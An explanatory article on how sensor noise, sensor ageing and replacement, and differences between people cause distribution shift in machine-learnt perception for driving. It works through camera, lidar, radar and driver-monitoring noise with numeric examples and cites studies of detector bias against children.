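# Sensor noise and human variation as sources of distribution shift in machine-learnt perception

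## What does it mean for a perception model's inputs to shift?

A perception model estimates the state of the world or of a person from sensor readings. In a car, the estimate might be "pedestrian ahead" or "driver inattentive". Drones and surgical robots use similar models. Engineers train the model on recorded readings, each paired with its correct answer, and then use it on new readings. The standard methods assume that the new readings will resemble the old ones, meaning that the same situations will occur about as often and produce similar readings.

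That assumption fails for many reasons, and two of them affect nearly every machine that works around people. Sensors are noisy, and they age and get dirty. People differ in appearance, physiology and behaviour, and a single person also changes, for instance by getting used to the machine. Either way, the model receives inputs unlike those it learnt from, a mismatch called distribution shift. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) gathered the early theory. Its opening chapter, by Amos Storkey, starts with a camera company that has written pattern-recognition software for its own cameras, now wants to sell it for use on others, and needs to know whether the differences between cameras matter.

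### From the scene to the brakes

*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024) divides image capture into four steps. Light from the scene reaches the camera, the sensor converts it into an electrical signal, the camera's electronics process that signal (reducing noise, correcting the white balance), and the camera outputs an image. Three settings affect the image's brightness. ISO sets the sensitivity, and a high value brightens the image but adds noise. A slow shutter admits more light but blurs whatever moves. A wide aperture also admits more light but leaves less of the scene in focus. The electronics can improve the signal afterwards, but they cannot restore detail that the sensor never captured.

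The perception model takes the image and returns an estimate, which a planner uses to choose an action. Traditional safety mechanisms check the planner's choice but, as *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) points out, often assume that the estimate is correct. A wrong estimate can therefore affect braking with little to stop it, although *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) stresses that an error in one component does not necessarily change what the vehicle does.

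A toy experiment makes the path visible. Sikar and Garcez (2024), in *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts*, took a network that steers a simulated car straight from images and added the same constant to every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255. At +80 the network was barely following the reference steering angle, and at +120 it had stopped steering in any useful sense; the two researchers put the limit of safety somewhere between +40 and +80. The road was the same throughout. (They used recorded frames, so a bad steering angle never altered the next image. In a moving car it would.)

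### One equation for the input

The chain up to the model fits in one line:

$$x = g(s, p, c, \varepsilon)$$

Here $x$ is the sensor reading, which is the only input the model receives. The scene $s$ covers the road, the objects on it, the light and the weather. The person $p$ is whoever matters for the estimate, either a pedestrian outside the car or the driver inside it. The sensor's settings and condition are $c$, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. The correct answer $y$ depends only on $s$ and $p$, since the camera's settings don't affect whether a pedestrian is there.

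| Term | What changes it in driving | How long one value lasts |
|---|---|---|
| $s$, scene | another city, snow, fog, roadworks | seconds to months |
| $p$, person | build, clothing, physiology, habits | as long as that person is in view or at the wheel |
| $c$, sensor settings and condition | exposure, a replacement camera, dirt on the lens | one shot, or the life of the device |
| $\varepsilon$, noise | a new random draw each time | one frame |

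Fog enters through $s$ and dirt on the lens through $c$, but both count as signal degradation, the loss or distortion of the signal on its way to the sensor. Deliberate attacks would need a separate term because, unlike noise and human variation, they are chosen to make the model fail. For example, someone might paint black lines on a road to pass for lane markings.

The equation is adapted from work on medical imaging. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) treat a scan as an imperfect measurement of anatomy that nobody observes directly, and ask which part of the process that produces the scan has changed. In one of their examples, a model is trained on high-resolution 3-tesla MRI scans of mostly older patients, then used in clinics with 1.5-tesla machines. The images differ because both the scanner and the patients' anatomy have changed. A driver-monitoring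 model has the same problem if its makers train it on young volunteers filmed with one camera, then sell it in a vehicle with a different camera and older buyers. Both $c$ and $p$ have changed, and a drop in accuracy does not show which change caused it.

Separating the terms takes an experiment that varies only one of them. In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) photographed the same 20 printed pictures at the same five lamp levels, changed only the exposure, and ran twelve set-ups of image classifiers on the results. Accuracy averaged 31% over the 27 manual settings and reached 54% with the camera's own auto exposure. Choosing the best setting for each picture and each classifier gave 79%, but this is an optimistic upper bound because the choice uses the right answer, and with 27 tries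 some of the correct classifications are luck. The best single setting for the whole set gave only 55%.

The same experiment shows that a robustness figure depends partly on the apparatus used to measure it. When Yuan and colleagues printed the pictures larger and left the lamp levels unchanged, accuracy under auto exposure rose to 86%. In the older benchmark, Lens, a method that picks the exposure at which the classifier is most confident, scored 49% on these 20 pictures, compared with 28% for auto exposure. In all four of the new set-ups, Lens scored slightly lower than auto exposure.

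### Kinds of shift

Write $P(x, y)$ for the probability that reading $x$ turns up together with correct answer $y$. Distribution shift means that this joint distribution differs between training and run time:

$$P_{\text{train}}(x, y) \neq P_{\text{run}}(x, y)$$

Since $P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$, the difference can lie in how often each reading occurs, in the right answer for a given reading, or in both.

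**Covariate shift** is a change in $P(x)$ while $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. It occurs, for example, when a model trained on dry summer days is used in snow. The images are different, but what counts as a pedestrian has not changed. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) splits driving conditions by scenery (rural or urban), season, weather, time of day and the other actors on the road. Human behaviour can also shift the inputs. *Forecasting the Past* (2026), which studies models that predict where road users will go, removed certain manoeuvres from the training data and included them in the test data. It also used a second data set in which the cities and the weather changed.

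Covariate shift can harm a model even though the right answer for each reading is unchanged. Storkey argues that it does no harm to a model that has captured the true relation between $x$ and $y$. Real models capture that relation only approximately, and mostly where training data were plentiful. In snow, a model receives readings of a kind that were scarce in its training data, and as Castro and colleagues note, nothing guarantees its performance on kinds of variation that the training data lack.

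**Concept shift** is a change in $P(y \mid x)$, so the same reading now has a different correct answer. A long, steady gaze at the road ahead might mean concentration in one driver and daydreaming in another. This can happen because the function $g$ in the equation discards information. Two people can therefore produce the same $x$ with different $y$, and a model that gets only $x$ cannot be right about both. Concept shift is also hard to detect, because the distribution of readings may stay the same. In that case, comparing new inputs with old ones won't reveal the problem. Detecting it would require correct answers for the new readings, which aren't available when the car is on the road.

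**A change in the mix of subgroups** leaves each group as it was and alters the proportions. Road testing produces this all the time. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) compared real test drives week by week and found more U-turns in some periods and more large vehicles cutting in. What that does to an error rate is simple arithmetic. Say a pedestrian detector errs on 2% of one group of people and on 12% of another. With a 90/10 mix its average error is

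$$0.9 \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 12\% = 3\%,$$

and with a 50/50 mix it is

$$0.5 \times 2\% + 0.5 \times 12\% = 7\%.$$

The error has more than doubled, although the model has not changed or become worse for any individual. The 3% depended on both the model and the test population, and it concealed the 12%. This is a reason to report results for each group separately, as in *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for shifts that occur in practice. In one benchmark, a model that classified land use from satellite images was 55.3% accurate in the Americas and 32.8% accurate in Africa. That benchmark usually evaluates models by their accuracy in the worst region.

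These categories overlap. If the group can be identified from the input, as winter can from a snowy street, a new mix of groups is ordinary covariate shift. If it can't, a new mix also changes $P(y \mid x)$. Suppose that 90% of the drivers in the training data who showed the steady gaze were attentive, but only half of those who show it in a new fleet are. Each kind of driver behaves as before, but the accuracy of the best guess from the gaze alone falls from 90% to 50%, which is no better than chance.

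Authors also classify these shifts differently. Ferreira and colleagues count sensor faults and bad weather as covariate shift, but use a separate term, semantic shift, for when a pedestrian detector trained in summer encounters people in winter clothes. They make the distinction because removing noise from the image or switching to a backup sensor may help with a faulty camera but doesn't help with unfamiliar clothing.

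### Noise that was there all along

Sensor noise causes a distribution shift when it gets stronger or changes its structure, not merely by being present. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, 2026) requires that at least one of the functions that generate the data change. The value of the noise, $\varepsilon$, is new in every frame, but if it comes from the same distribution as in training, the model has already had the chance to learn to handle it.

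A simple example is a detector that measures a single feature and reports a pedestrian whenever the reading exceeds 1. Readings are normally distributed around 0 when the road is empty and around 2 when a pedestrian is present, and the two cases are equally common. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the threshold lies two standard deviations from either mean, and 2.3% of readings fall on the wrong side even without any shift. If the standard deviation then doubles to 1, the threshold is only one standard deviation from either mean, and the error rate rises to 15.9%, about seven times as high. Retraining the detector on the noisier data would not reduce this error, because 1 is still the best threshold.

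Strictly speaking, this is more than covariate shift, because $P(y \mid x)$ changes too. Given a reading of 1.5, the probability of a pedestrian is about 98% at the lower noise level and about 73% at the higher one. The best guess is still a pedestrian, but a planner that relies on the old probability will be overconfident. Storkey notes that a change in some cause other than the input will usually alter $P(y \mid x)$ as well. Much of the literature calls this covariate shift anyway, which does little harm as long as only the best guess matters.

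A change in the type of noise can be as harmful as a change in its strength. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, 2018) reports that networks trained on one type of image distortion beat human observers on that type but did very poorly on others. Training on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, did not carry over to uniform noise, which disturbs every pixel a little. A later review, *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023), adds that networks trained on a variety of distortions, including salt-and-pepper noise, still could not handle uniform noise. These networks date from the late 2010s, so the gap may be a different size today. The type of noise still matters, so describing training data as noisy is not enough without specifying the type.

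### What averages out

The earlier detector with a noise level of 1 could average four frames before it decides. If the noise is independent from frame to frame, upward and downward fluctuations partly cancel, and averaging four frames halves the spread. This brings the error rate back down from 15.9% to 2.3%.

If the detector has its original low noise but a replacement camera adds 1 to every reading, readings from empty roads scatter around the threshold of 1, and half of them set off an alarm. Averaging over time cancels variation that is independent from frame to frame, but it doesn't remove an offset that belongs to the device and is the same in every frame. Raising the threshold to 2 corrects the problem, but somebody has to find out about the offset first.

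Differences between people, like those caused by the replacement camera, persist across frames. A pedestrian keeps the same coat from one frame to the next, and a driver has the same face and similar habits for the whole trip. An average error rate, such as the 12% in the earlier example, doesn't show whether the detector misses each member of the group in a random 12% of frames or misses the same 12% of people in every frame. In the first case, it misses a given person twice in a row only 1.4% of the time, and a few more frames nearly eliminate the problem. In the second, more frames don't help. Real systems lie somewhere between, because consecutive frames share the same light and pose, so their errors are never fully independent.

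Test data have the same limitation. Baek and colleagues took five auto-exposure shots of every picture to average over the slightly different settings the camera may choose each time. But they took all 202,000 images with one camera, and no number of further shots with it would show how another camera of the same model differs. That would require testing more cameras, just as learning how drivers differ requires filming more drivers, since more hours of video of one driver reveal little about another.

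## How does noise enter camera, lidar, radar and body-sensor data?

Whether noise averages out over time depends on how the sensor produces it. A camera measures light, a lidar times laser pulses, a radar compares radio echoes with their surroundings, and a heart-rate sensor measures light that comes back through the skin. Each method has random errors that change with each reading and persistent errors specific to the device.

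### Counting light

A camera pixel converts incoming photons into electrons, and the electronics then measure the charge. Photons arrive at random moments, so two exposures of the same steady lamp give slightly different counts. This variation is **photon shot noise**. It follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean, so a pixel that collects $N$ electrons on average has a shot noise of $\sqrt{N}$. Measuring the charge adds **read noise**, which comes from the electronics and is about the same in bright and dark pixels. Independent variances add up. With a read noise of $r$ electrons, the total variance and the signal-to-noise ratio are

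$$\sigma^2 = N + r^2, \qquad \text{SNR} = \frac{N}{\sqrt{N + r^2}}.$$

For a read noise of 5 electrons this gives:

| Electrons collected | Noise in electrons | Signal-to-noise ratio | Read noise's share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.9 | 1.7 | 71% |
| 100 | 11.2 | 8.9 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 32.0 | 31.2 | 2.4% |
| 10,000 | 100.1 | 99.9 | 0.2% |

Bright pixels have more noise than dark ones, but less relative to their signal. If a coat reflects 10% less light than the wall behind it, the difference at 10,000 electrons is 1,000 electrons, ten times the noise. At 100 electrons the difference is 10, slightly less than the noise, so a single pixel can't show where the coat ends. A patch of 100 pixels still can, because averaging over the patch cuts the noise to a tenth. At night, then, a nearby pedestrian may remain visible while a distant one, who covers too few pixels to average out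 the noise, does not.

Heat also frees electrons in the sensor, even without light, and this **dark current** builds up during the exposure. The camera can subtract its average, but the number of dark electrons fluctuates as the number of photons does, and this fluctuation adds a third term to the variance. With 75 dark electrons on top of the 100 from the scene, the variance is $100 + 75 + 25 = 200$ and the signal-to-noise ratio falls from 8.9 to 7.1. A camera behind a sun-heated windscreen therefore produces noisier images than the same camera on a cold morning, even with the same light and settings.

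Pixels also differ from one another. Some have a higher baseline, some convert light a little more efficiently, and a few "hot" pixels leak so much charge that they appear as bright dots. Rows or columns that share electronics can form stripes. This **fixed-pattern noise** is the same in every frame, so averaging frames does not remove it. The camera can record a frame in darkness and subtract it, but that frame has its own read noise, so subtracting it doubles the read-noise variance and raises the read noise by 41%. Subtraction also removes only the differences in baseline. If the pixels' sensitivity varies by 1%, the error is 1 electron at a signal of 100 electrons and 100 electrons at a signal of 10,000, where it equals the shot noise. Because this error grows in proportion to the signal, more light cannot raise the signal-to-noise ratio above 100.

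A camera pixel can hold only a limited amount of charge. Under a low sun or oncoming headlights it fills up, and any further light doesn't change its value. A full pixel gives the same value in every frame, so it looks free of noise even though it has lost all the detail.

### From the raw reading to the finished image

The formula describes the raw reading. Perception models usually receive an image that the camera has already processed, and the processing reshapes the noise.

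In most colour cameras, each pixel has a red, green or blue filter and so measures only one colour. Demosaicing fills in the other two from neighbouring pixels. In its simplest form, the green value at a red pixel is the mean of the four green pixels around it. If those four have independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise in the filled-in value has standard deviation $\sigma/2$ and a correlation of 0.5 with the noise in each of the four. After demosaicing, the noise therefore alternates between strong and weak from one pixel to the next and is correlated between neighbours.

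Denoising algorithms have to separate noise from detail, and none gets this right every time. A single black pixel in a red surface is probably noise, but an irregular black patch is probably part of the scene. Most cameras smooth more strongly as the ISO setting rises. A night image can therefore look fairly clean but have lost the texture of a coat or a road surface along with the noise.

Tone mapping brightens the shadows so that dark and bright areas fit into one image. It multiplies the noise in each area by the local slope of the brightness curve. Take the simple curve

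$$\text{output} = 255\sqrt{N/10{,}000}.$$

On a linear scale from 0 to 255, the noise would be about 0.3 levels at 100 electrons and 2.6 levels at 10,000. The square-root curve makes the two nearly equal, at 1.4 and 1.3 levels. In the deepest shadows, at 10 electrons, the noise with this curve is roughly 2.4 levels. The darkest areas are now the noisiest, whereas in the raw reading the brightest are. A curve that brightens the shadows further makes them noisier still.

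Compression then divides the image into blocks and discards fine variation that people hardly notice. This removes weak noise, but stronger noise leaves block-shaped traces. Video compression also reuses parts of earlier frames, so an error can carry over into later ones, and averaging four frames no longer halves the noise.

A common textbook model adds Gaussian noise of equal strength to every pixel independently. Applied to a finished image, it imitates camera noise poorly because it adds as much noise to the sky as to the shadows and ignores correlations between the noise in neighbouring pixels. A closer imitation adds noise to the raw electron counts, then applies the camera's processing to the noisy counts. The difference matters for synthetic corruptions because, in Geirhos's experiments, training on one type of noise gave little protection against another.

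### Timing laser pulses

A lidar sends out laser pulses and calculates distance from the time until the echo arrives:

$$R = \frac{ct}{2},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light and $t$ is the travel time there and back. A timing error of one nanosecond moves a point by 15 cm. This **range jitter** grows as the echo weakens, because noise then has more influence on the moment at which the signal crosses the detection threshold. It is mostly independent from pulse to pulse. A flat wall looks slightly rough but stays where it is.

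An echo below the threshold produces no point. Black paint absorbs much of the pulse, a sheet of glass or a wet road can reflect it away from the sensor, and a distant object sends back too little. A beam that goes into open sky leaves the same gap, so a missing return does not show that the space is empty. The filter in *GeLiFiSH* (Stathoulopoulos and Nikolakopoulos, 2026), which picks out moving objects in lidar scans, therefore counts a spot as free only if a beam passed through it and came back from something farther away. It does not treat a missing return as evidence that a spot is free or occupied.

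Losing a few points can matter because distant people produce so few. The same filter sorts its measurements into bins 0.3 degrees wide, roughly the beam spacing of a dense lidar, and a pedestrian at 50 m covers about two bins. On a lidar with 16 beams two degrees apart, neighbouring beams are about 1.7 m apart vertically at that distance, so perhaps only one hits the person. If a laser or its detector fails, a ring of points is missing from every scan. Like fixed-pattern noise in a camera, the gap left by this **lost beam** does not average out over repeated scans.

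Points can also appear where there is no object. In **crosstalk**, the detector picks up a pulse from a different laser, in the same unit or on another car, and the software calculates a distance from the wrong travel time. A pulse that bounces off two surfaces takes a longer path than a direct reflection, which can place a point below the road. Stathoulopoulos and Nikolakopoulos discard such points before they estimate where the ground is.

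Fog weakens the echo in a way that engineers can calculate. By the Beer–Lambert law, the share of light that survives a path through uniform fog falls exponentially with the length of the path. A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, on the way out and on the way back:

$$\frac{P_{\text{fog}}}{P_{\text{clear}}} = e^{-2\alpha R}$$

Here $P$ is the received power, $R$ the distance to the object and $\alpha$ the extinction coefficient, which measures how quickly the fog removes light. At $\alpha = 0.02$ per metre, an object at 50 m returns $e^{-2}$, or about 13.5%, of its clear-air signal. The share is 36.8% at 25 m and 1.8% at 100 m. This fog is not thick, since a person could still see for 150 to 200 m.

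The loss comes on top of the ordinary weakening with distance, which goes roughly as $1/R^2$ for a surface wider than the beam. Suppose a lidar can just detect a certain dark car at 200 m in clear air. In this fog, it can detect the car only where

$$\frac{e^{-0.04R}}{R^2} \geq \frac{1}{200^2},$$

that is, within about 60 m. The echo fades smoothly as the car moves away, but because of the threshold, the points on the car vanish over a short stretch. The perception model gets a scan with no car in it, not a scan with a faint car.

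Fog scatters some of the beam's light back to the detector. This **backscatter** can be stronger than the echo from the car, and a lidar that keeps only the strongest echo then records a false point from the fog in place of a real one from the car. *Sensing and Machine Learning for Automotive Perception* (Pandharipande, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) shows driving recordings in which snow fills the lidar frames with dense clouds of false points.

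### Finding echoes among clutter

Automotive radar works at wavelengths of about 4 mm, hundreds of times the size of a fog droplet, so fog hardly weakens its signal. But radar captures much less detail. In nuScenes, a widely used driving data set, a vehicle may have fewer than ten radar points, according to Pandharipande and colleagues.

The radar transmits a tone that rises in frequency. Comparing the echo with the outgoing tone gives the distance, and comparing the echoes of successive tones gives the speed. This produces a grid in which each cell holds the echo power at one distance and speed. Many cells contain only noise or **clutter**, meaning unwanted echoes from the road surface, guard rails or bridges. A common way to find objects is constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detection, which compares each cell with the average power of the cells around it. The average excludes the cells immediately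 next to the one being tested, because a strong echo may spill into them.

CFAR adapts its threshold to the surroundings, so a strong echo can hide a weaker one nearby. If the threshold is ten times the average of 16 neighbouring cells, each with a power of 1, a bicycle with a power of 100 is detected. If a lorry with a power of 1,000 then enters one of those cells, the average rises to about 63 and the threshold to about 634, and the radar misses the bicycle although its echo has not changed.

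The false alarm rate is constant only if the noise has the distribution that the designers assumed. As Pandharipande and colleagues note, averaging the neighbouring cells is the best method when the amplitude of noise and interference follows a Rayleigh distribution, which may not hold in practice. If it does hold, the threshold in the example produces a false alarm in

$$\left(1 + \frac{10}{16}\right)^{-16} \approx 0.04\%$$

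of the empty cells, or about 42 in a grid of 100,000. Clutter with more frequent strong peaks produces more. Some newer perception models skip the threshold and take the whole grid as input. They keep the weak echoes that CFAR would discard, but a change in the clutter, for instance when the car enters a tunnel, then reaches the model unfiltered.

**Multipath ghosts** appear when the radar wave reflects off another surface on its way to or from an object. Suppose the wave travels 30 m directly to a car ahead and returns along a 34 m path off a guard rail. The radar halves the 64 m total and places a second car 32 m away, in the direction of the rail. Averaging won't remove the ghost, because it moves with the real car and persists for many frames.

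**Interference** comes from other transmitters in the same band. Another car's radar can produce a false peak if its signal is synchronised with the receiver's own. More often it raises the noise in many cells at once, so the detection threshold rises and the radar misses weak echoes, such as those from pedestrians. Interference should get worse as more cars carry radar, so older recordings may contain less of it than new cars will encounter.

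### Measuring the driver

Inside the car, the noise is often larger than the signal. An optical heart-rate sensor shines light into the skin and measures how much comes back. Each heartbeat pushes blood into the vessels and changes the reading, often by only a percent or two. Moving the wrist shifts the sensor, squeezes the skin and may let in daylight, any of which can change the reading more than the heartbeat does. Filtering removes such **motion artefacts** only where movement and pulse differ in frequency. A pulse of 90 beats per minute has a frequency of 1.5 Hz, the same as a hand tapping the steering wheel three times every two seconds. An accelerometer next to the sensor helps, because it records the movement but not the pulse.

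Radar can measure a driver's heartbeat without contact, but the heartbeat moves the chest by only a fraction of a millimetre, while breathing moves it by millimetres. Pandharipande and colleagues report that breathing and body movements disturb radar measurements of both heart rate and blinking.

Skin-conductance sensors pass a tiny current between two electrodes. Sweat makes skin conduct better, so engineers use higher conductance as a sign of stress. The reading also rises with the area of contact. If a firmer grip enlarges that area by 10%, a reading of 5 microsiemens rises by about 0.5 microsiemens, which is well within the range of a genuine stress response. For electrodes in a steering wheel, this error is worse than random noise because drivers tend to tighten their grip when they are likely to feel stress. A driver who takes one hand off the wheel may also break the contact and lose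 the signal.

In-cabin cameras perform worse in low or changing light, as Pandharipande and colleagues point out. Many eye trackers therefore use infrared lamps. The tracker locates the pupil and the lamp's small reflection on the eye, and calculates the direction of gaze from the distance between them. Glasses add other reflections, which can cover the pupil or be mistaken for the lamp's reflection. Sunlight also contains infrared light and can overwhelm the lamp's light, and some sunglasses block infrared.

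The frames that an eye tracker loses are not a random sample, because the eyelids and the angle of the head hide the pupil more often when the driver looks down. Say the tracker works in 95% of frames when the driver looks at the road and in 50% when the driver looks at a phone. If the driver spends 20% of the time on the phone, the phone's share of the usable frames is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.5}{0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.95} \approx 11.6\%.$$

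The recording shows little more than half of the real distraction, and recording for longer won't correct it.

### Dirt, age and drift

Some changes, such as dirt building up on a lens, are too slow to notice from one drive to the next. The dirt covers the same part of the image in every frame, and because it is so close to the camera, it is out of focus and lowers the contrast of a wider area. Dirt on a lidar window weakens the signal twice, because the light crosses the window on its way out and again on its way back. A film that absorbs 30% on each pass leaves $0.7^2 = 49\%$ of the signal.

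Sensors also wear over time, and cleaning cannot reverse this. Pandharipande and colleagues name very high and low temperatures, dust and humidity as influences on a sensor's performance over its lifetime, and conclude that makers must weatherproof the sensors or plan to service them. A camera may gain hot pixels, its plastic cover may turn cloudy and a laser may lose power. Two cars of the same model can age differently depending on where their owners drive and park, so tests on new cars are a poor guide to the state of the fleet five years later.

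**Calibration drift** is a growing difference between the sensor's real position or response and the values the software has stored. If vibration or a minor knock turns a camera by half a degree, an object 50 m ahead appears 44 cm to one side, which is enough to make a pedestrian on the kerb appear to be in the lane. If the software combines camera and lidar data, lidar points from the pedestrian may land on the wall behind them in the camera image.

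Embacher, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection*, isolated the effect of camera position by simulating two sets of six cameras on the same car. One set was placed as on a typical SUV, and the other was 50 cm lower and closer together, as on a very small car. The lenses and traffic were identical, yet detectors trained on one set lost accuracy on the other. BEVFormer was among the most robust. It places a grid over the surroundings and uses the known position of each camera to find where every grid point falls in the images. This helps only while the stored positions are correct. If a camera drifts unnoticed, the detector takes its information from the wrong pixels.

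### A new sensor in an old system

Replacing a sensor changes the inputs in a single step. *Automated Generation of Transformations to Mitigate Sensor Hardware Migration in ADS* (von Stein, Wang and Elbaum, 2024) lists replacements at several automated-driving companies. Waymo went from ordinary to fisheye lenses, Argo raised the resolution of the cameras around its cars and lowered that of the front stereo pair, and Tesla went from black-and-white to colour images. In an article by UVA Engineering, von Stein adds that owners and garages can cause the same problem by swapping sensors after the car has left the factory.

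Such a change can lower a detector's accuracy on real recordings. Tanaka, Tan and Yamashita (2025), in *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection*, used recordings from two vehicles in Japan, labelled by the same rules. The RoboTaxi has a 128-beam lidar on the roof and 16-beam units around it. The RoboBus has 40-beam and short-range 64-beam lidars at the front, the rear and the front corners. The accuracy measure was mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. On RoboBus recordings, a detector trained on that vehicle's data scored 62.0, while the same type of detector trained on RoboTaxi data scored 53.1. Further training on a tenth of the RoboBus data raised the second detector's score to 61.8.

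The loss of 8.9 points probably overstates the effect of the lidars. On pedestrians, the detector trained only on the RoboTaxi scored 65.0 with the unfamiliar lidars, slightly more than the 63.9 of a detector trained on both vehicles. The big difference was on buses, where the two detectors scored 36.4 and 86.6. Over the other four classes, they averaged 57.2 and 58.9. Even with its own lidars, the RoboTaxi detector scored only 49.7 on buses, and adding the RoboBus recordings to the training data raised that to 66.4. The RoboTaxi data may have contained too few buses. On this evidence, a new lidar layout lowers scores somewhat, but limitations in the training data recorded with the old layout may lower them more.

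How much a change of lidar matters also depends on how the model represents the scan. Abou Haidar, Chariot and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment*, tested models that assign every lidar point to a class such as "car" or "pavement". The test recordings came from Paris and a 32-beam lidar. The models had learnt either from nuScenes, recorded with the same type of lidar, or from SemanticKITTI, recorded with a 64-beam lidar. The scores give the average overlap between predicted and correct classes, in per cent:

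| Model | Form in which it processes the scan | Trained with the same type of lidar | Trained with a 64-beam lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| CENet | flat image | 31.6 | 2.9 |
| FRNet | flat image, plus single points | 28.5 | 3.4 |
| HARP-NeXt | several forms, including a flat image | 28.7 | 18.8 |
| Minkowski | small cubes of space | 32.5 | 33.3 |
| KPConv | single points | 11.4 | 22.1 |

The two columns differ in more than the lidar. The training data come from different cities and have different lists of classes, and every score is low even with the same type of lidar. But those differences affected all five models, so they cannot by themselves explain why CENet's score collapsed and Minkowski's did not. A plausible reason is the form of the input. CENet unrolls each scan into a flat image with roughly one row per beam, so a change from 64 beams to 32 alters the shape of every object in the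 image. Minkowski uses a grid of cubes, in which a car keeps its shape but contains fewer points.

A better sensor can cause problems too. In a driving simulator, von Stein and colleagues took a network that could steer a car along ten difficult 100 m stretches without leaving the road, then changed the car's camera, trying a fisheye lens, a shorter depth of field, a lower resolution and a higher one. Their remedy, PreFixer, is a second network that converts each new image into an approximation of what the old camera would have recorded. With it, the car covered between 87.2 and 93.0 m on average, depending on the change. Hand-written conversions did nearly as well, at 84.4 to 90.0 m. Retraining the steering network on old images altered by software to resemble the new camera's did far worse, at 37 to 64 m, with the worst result for the higher resolution. The comparison does not include a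 car with the new camera and no remedy, so it does not show how much of the distance each remedy recovered.

PreFixer learns from pairs of images taken by the old and new cameras side by side, and as few as 5,000 pairs were enough for most of the changes. A manufacturer can collect these pairs before it switches suppliers, but a garage that replaces a broken camera usually cannot. The alternative is to retrain the perception model, which requires new training data from the changed sensor (*Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*, 2020).

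A software update that denoises more strongly or brightens shadows more can change the images a model receives from the same camera, and it can reach every car in a fleet within days. AutoSens' *Differentiable ISP for Rapid Camera Domain Adaptation in Autonomous Driving* (2026), a conference talk, groups new tuning of the control unit with new sensors and new optics. The speakers propose leaving the validated perception model unchanged and adjusting the image processing until raw frames from the new set-up yield images that suit the model. Engineers who have kept raw recordings can also test an update before release by running old drives through the new processing and comparing the model's estimates. Finished images can't be used for this because they have already lost the necessary information.

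## How do differences between the people around a machine change what its model sees?

Even a noiseless sensor would give varied readings, because the people in front of it vary. Pedestrians, cyclists and traffic officers differ in appearance (height, clothing, skin tone, a wheelchair, a heavy load), in posture and gesture, and in how they move through traffic. In the equation for the input, $p$ represents all of these differences.

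Differences between people can change only a model's inputs or also what those inputs mean, depending on what the model estimates. When someone stands at the kerb, a detector only has to report that a person is there, which is correct in every town. A trajectory predictor has to estimate where that person will be in two or three seconds. Suppose 80% of people in this position wait for the car in the town where engineers recorded the training data, but only 40% do in the town where the car now drives. The same sensor reading then requires the opposite prediction, a change known as concept shift.

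| What differs | Effect on a detector | Effect on a trajectory predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance, such as a wheelchair or a child's height | unfamiliar inputs | unfamiliar inputs |
| Posture and gesture, such as a raised hand | unfamiliar inputs | a different meaning, if the gesture stands for something else |
| Movement, such as crossing between junctions | people in places where the training data had few | a different meaning, if local custom differs |

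The mix of groups can also change on its own. Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, points out that children are often at school during working hours, so photographs from those hours contain few of them. A detector on a street near a school in the afternoon encounters the same kinds of people in different proportions.

### Children, women and men

A detector draws a box around each person it finds. The miss rate is the share of people for whom none of its boxes matches the correct one. Two boxes usually match if the area where they overlap is at least 50% of the total area they cover together.

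Brandão took the published results of 33 detection methods on 589 people in photographs of streets and other urban scenes, and labelled each person by age and sex. The 24 best methods all missed children more often than adults, on average 1.4 times as often. The difference between the sexes was not statistically significant. However, only about 40 of the people were children, few of the methods used deep networks, and the photographs were not taken from cars.

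Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, ran a much larger comparison. They tested eight deep-learning detectors on 8,311 images from driving data sets, and labelled people who were at least 50 pixels tall and hardly hidden. They later revised the paper and renamed it *Bias Behind the Wheel*. These are the revised miss rates, averaged over the eight detectors:

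| Group | People labelled | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 19,524 | 23.8% |
| Children | 591 | 43.9% |
| Men | 8,805 | 20.3% |
| Women | 7,265 | 21.5% |
| Lighter skin | 2,724 | 30.2% |
| Darker skin | 789 | 29.7% |

The gap of 20 points between children and adults appeared in every detector and was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and data set. In relative terms, it was largest for the most accurate detectors. Faster R-CNN missed 5.2% of adults and 26.1% of children, five times the rate, while PRNet missed 44.7% of adults and 61.3% of children. Because children made up 3% of the labelled people, the overall miss rate was about 24.3%, barely above the figure for adults.

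Size in the image is the obvious explanation for why detectors miss children more often than adults. A 1.2 m child at 20 m is as many pixels tall as a 1.8 m adult at 30 m, and detectors do worse on small figures. Li and colleagues found that the boxes around children, and those around people the detectors missed, were all at most 400 pixels tall. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because many adults have boxes that small too. Comparing children with adults whose boxes are equally tall would show whether size explains the whole gap. Any remaining gap would have to come from something else, such as body proportions, the way children run and bend down, or their rarity in the training data. Even if size explains the whole gap, the child in this example is 10 m closer to the car than the adult who appears equally tall.

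Li and colleagues also removed four-fifths of the adults from the test data at random, and the gap persisted. This is unsurprising, because the miss rate within one group hardly depends on how many people from another group are in the test. Finding out whether more children in the *training* data would help requires retraining the detectors.

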